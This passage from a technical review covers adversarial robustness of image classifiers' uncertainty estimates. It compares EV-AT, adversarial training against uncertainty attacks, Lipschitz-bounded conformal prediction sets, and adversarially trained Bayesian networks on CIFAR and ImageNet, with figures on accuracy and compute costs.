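The tests cover only small images. On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, IKL-AT did better than EV-AT on both measures (47.93% against 46.93%, and an AUGRC of 17.52 against 18.02). EV-AT had the better AUGRC with the other three augmentations. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels, EV-AT raised accuracy under attack only from 18.5% to 19.0% with one augmentation, though clean accuracy rose by three points.

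### Does adversarial training protect uncertainty?

The group that defined overconfidence and underconfidence attacks later asked whether ordinary adversarial training already defends against them. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) measured the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can produce for an image within the budget.

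Their theoretical argument covers two classes. Let $z$ be the true probability of one class and $\beta$ the most by which an attacker can shift the network's output. At the equilibrium of adversarial training, the network outputs

$$z - \beta(2z - 1).$$

With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the output is 0.74, so the network is less confident than it should be. With two classes, uncertainty is highest at the decision boundary, so an attack that cannot change the label cannot raise uncertainty to its maximum. Ledda and colleagues add that a network with high initial uncertainty is harder to make confident. This part of the argument is weaker, because high initial uncertainty also gives an attack more room to lower it.

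They tested 15 CIFAR-10 and eight ImageNet networks from RobustBench with 150 PGD steps. On CIFAR-10, the average span ranged from 0.335 to 0.920, excluding one network whose masked gradients made its result unreliable. The maximum entropy for ten classes is 2.30, so attackers could move the uncertainty across 15% to 40% of its possible range. On ImageNet, the spans covered 20% to 33% of the possible range.

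Robust accuracy was a poor guide to the span of an individual network. On CIFAR-10, the network with the widest span had 63.9% robust accuracy, while a small network with 52.5% had the narrowest reliable span. The network with the widest span also failed badly on attacked images from unfamiliar classes. It gave a random unfamiliar image higher entropy than a random familiar one 84% of the time, but attacking the unfamiliar images reduced this to 35%, worse than chance. For five other robust networks, the figure fell from 82–84% to 64–68%.

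A moderate span can reverse a ranking, so Ledda and colleagues go too far in concluding that robust networks need no separate defence against attacks on uncertainty. Suppose a right answer has an entropy of 0.5 and a wrong one 0.8, and an attacker can move each by 0.2 in either direction. Raising the first to 0.7 and lowering the second to 0.6 makes the wrong answer look more certain. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack works this way, and it also defeated an adversarially trained network at their larger budget. Ledda and colleagues also study only the entropy of single networks, so their results do not show whether disagreement within an ensemble would be harder to manipulate.

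### Prediction sets that hold under attack

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single answer. It scores how badly each possible label fits the input and keeps those with scores at or below a threshold chosen using held-out data.

An attacker can push the correct label's score over the threshold and so remove it from the set. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, prevent this by raising the threshold $q$ by the largest change an attack could cause:

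$$\left\{ y : s(\tilde{x}, y) \le q + L_n L_s \epsilon \right\}.$$

Here $s$ is the score, $\tilde{x}$ is the possibly attacked input, $L_n$ is the network's Lipschitz constant and $L_s$ is that of the function that turns the network's output into $s$. They use

$$s(x, y) = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_y - b)/T}},$$

where the developer chooses $b$ and $T$. The steepest slope of this function is $L_s = 1/(4T)$. With $T = 0.1$, a network constant of 1 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.03, the threshold rises by 0.075, for example from 0.80 to 0.875.

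On CIFAR-10 with this budget, the sets contained an average of 1.89 labels. CAS, a method based on randomised smoothing, averaged 2.30 labels on the same network, and its test run took 2,615 seconds instead of 10. On ImageNet with a budget of 0.02, the Lipschitz method returned 111 labels on average, while CAS with 1,024 noisy copies returned all 1,000. A set of 111 labels is still too large for most uses. The Lipschitz sets contained the correct label 97.4% of the time when the target was 90%, so the allowance for attacks was larger than these images required.

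The budgets are also tiny. A budget of 0.03 lets an attacker change 58 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by one step each on the 0 to 255 scale. For users who prefer small sets, Massena and colleagues offer the option of keeping the threshold unchanged and using a second held-out sample to calculate how far coverage could fall under attack. Neither version restores the coverage guarantee under distribution shift.

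### Adversarially trained Bayesian networks

Feng and colleagues showed that Bayesian networks without adversarial training fail under correctly implemented attacks, but training them on adversarial examples might still help. *Adv-BNN* (2018) reports that this combination increases robustness by a large margin. Its attack draws new weights at each PGD step, so each step follows the gradient of one random network, although the prediction averages over many.

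Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, averaged the gradient over several draws before each step, and also retuned the ordinary adversarially trained network used for comparison. The table gives accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes.

| Training | Clean | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
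| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on averaged attacks | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The ordinary network, for which there is nothing to average, had 53.9% clean accuracy, 30.6% at the smaller budget and 10.8% at the larger one. The claimed advantage in robustness therefore disappears under the stronger attack. Training on averaged attacks gives a small lead, which Zimmermann thinks may only reflect the choice of settings. The original version still has six points more clean accuracy than the ordinary network, with about the same robustness at the smaller budget. This might be useful if it held on other datasets.

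A more recent proposal treats the attack itself as uncertain. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, average each training label's probability over a distribution of attacked inputs $x'$, which gives the posterior

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{i} \mathbb{E}_{x_i' \mid x_i, \theta}\left[p(y_i \mid x_i', \theta)\right].$$

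Standard adversarial training is the limiting case with one worst-case attack per image and one set of weights. Arce and colleagues report that training on a distribution of attacks can also protect against kinds of attack not used in training. They tested the method only on MNIST and small regression datasets, so their results do not show that it would work on harder images.

### Costs in training and at prediction

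EV-AT adds little time to adversarial training. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 363 seconds, compared with 354 for IKL-AT and 545 for TRADES-AWP. The 200 passes in the benchmark would take about 20 hours with EV-AT and 30 with TRADES-AWP. Averaging the gradient in a Bayesian attack requires much more computation, because ten draws per step turn a ten-step attack into 100 gradient computations per image.

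Lipschitz-bounded networks can be trained without generating attacks. In a small test by Massena and colleagues, the constraints added 20% to training time with batches of 1,024 images and 10% with batches of 2,048.

| Combination | Attacks during training | Network runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| EV-AT | yes | 1 |
| Conformal sets, Lipschitz network | no | 1 |
| Conformal sets, smoothing (CAS) | no | 1,024 |
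| Adv-BNN | yes | 40 |

On ImageNet, the difference in runs meant 0.012 seconds per image for the Lipschitz method and 7.92 seconds for CAS.
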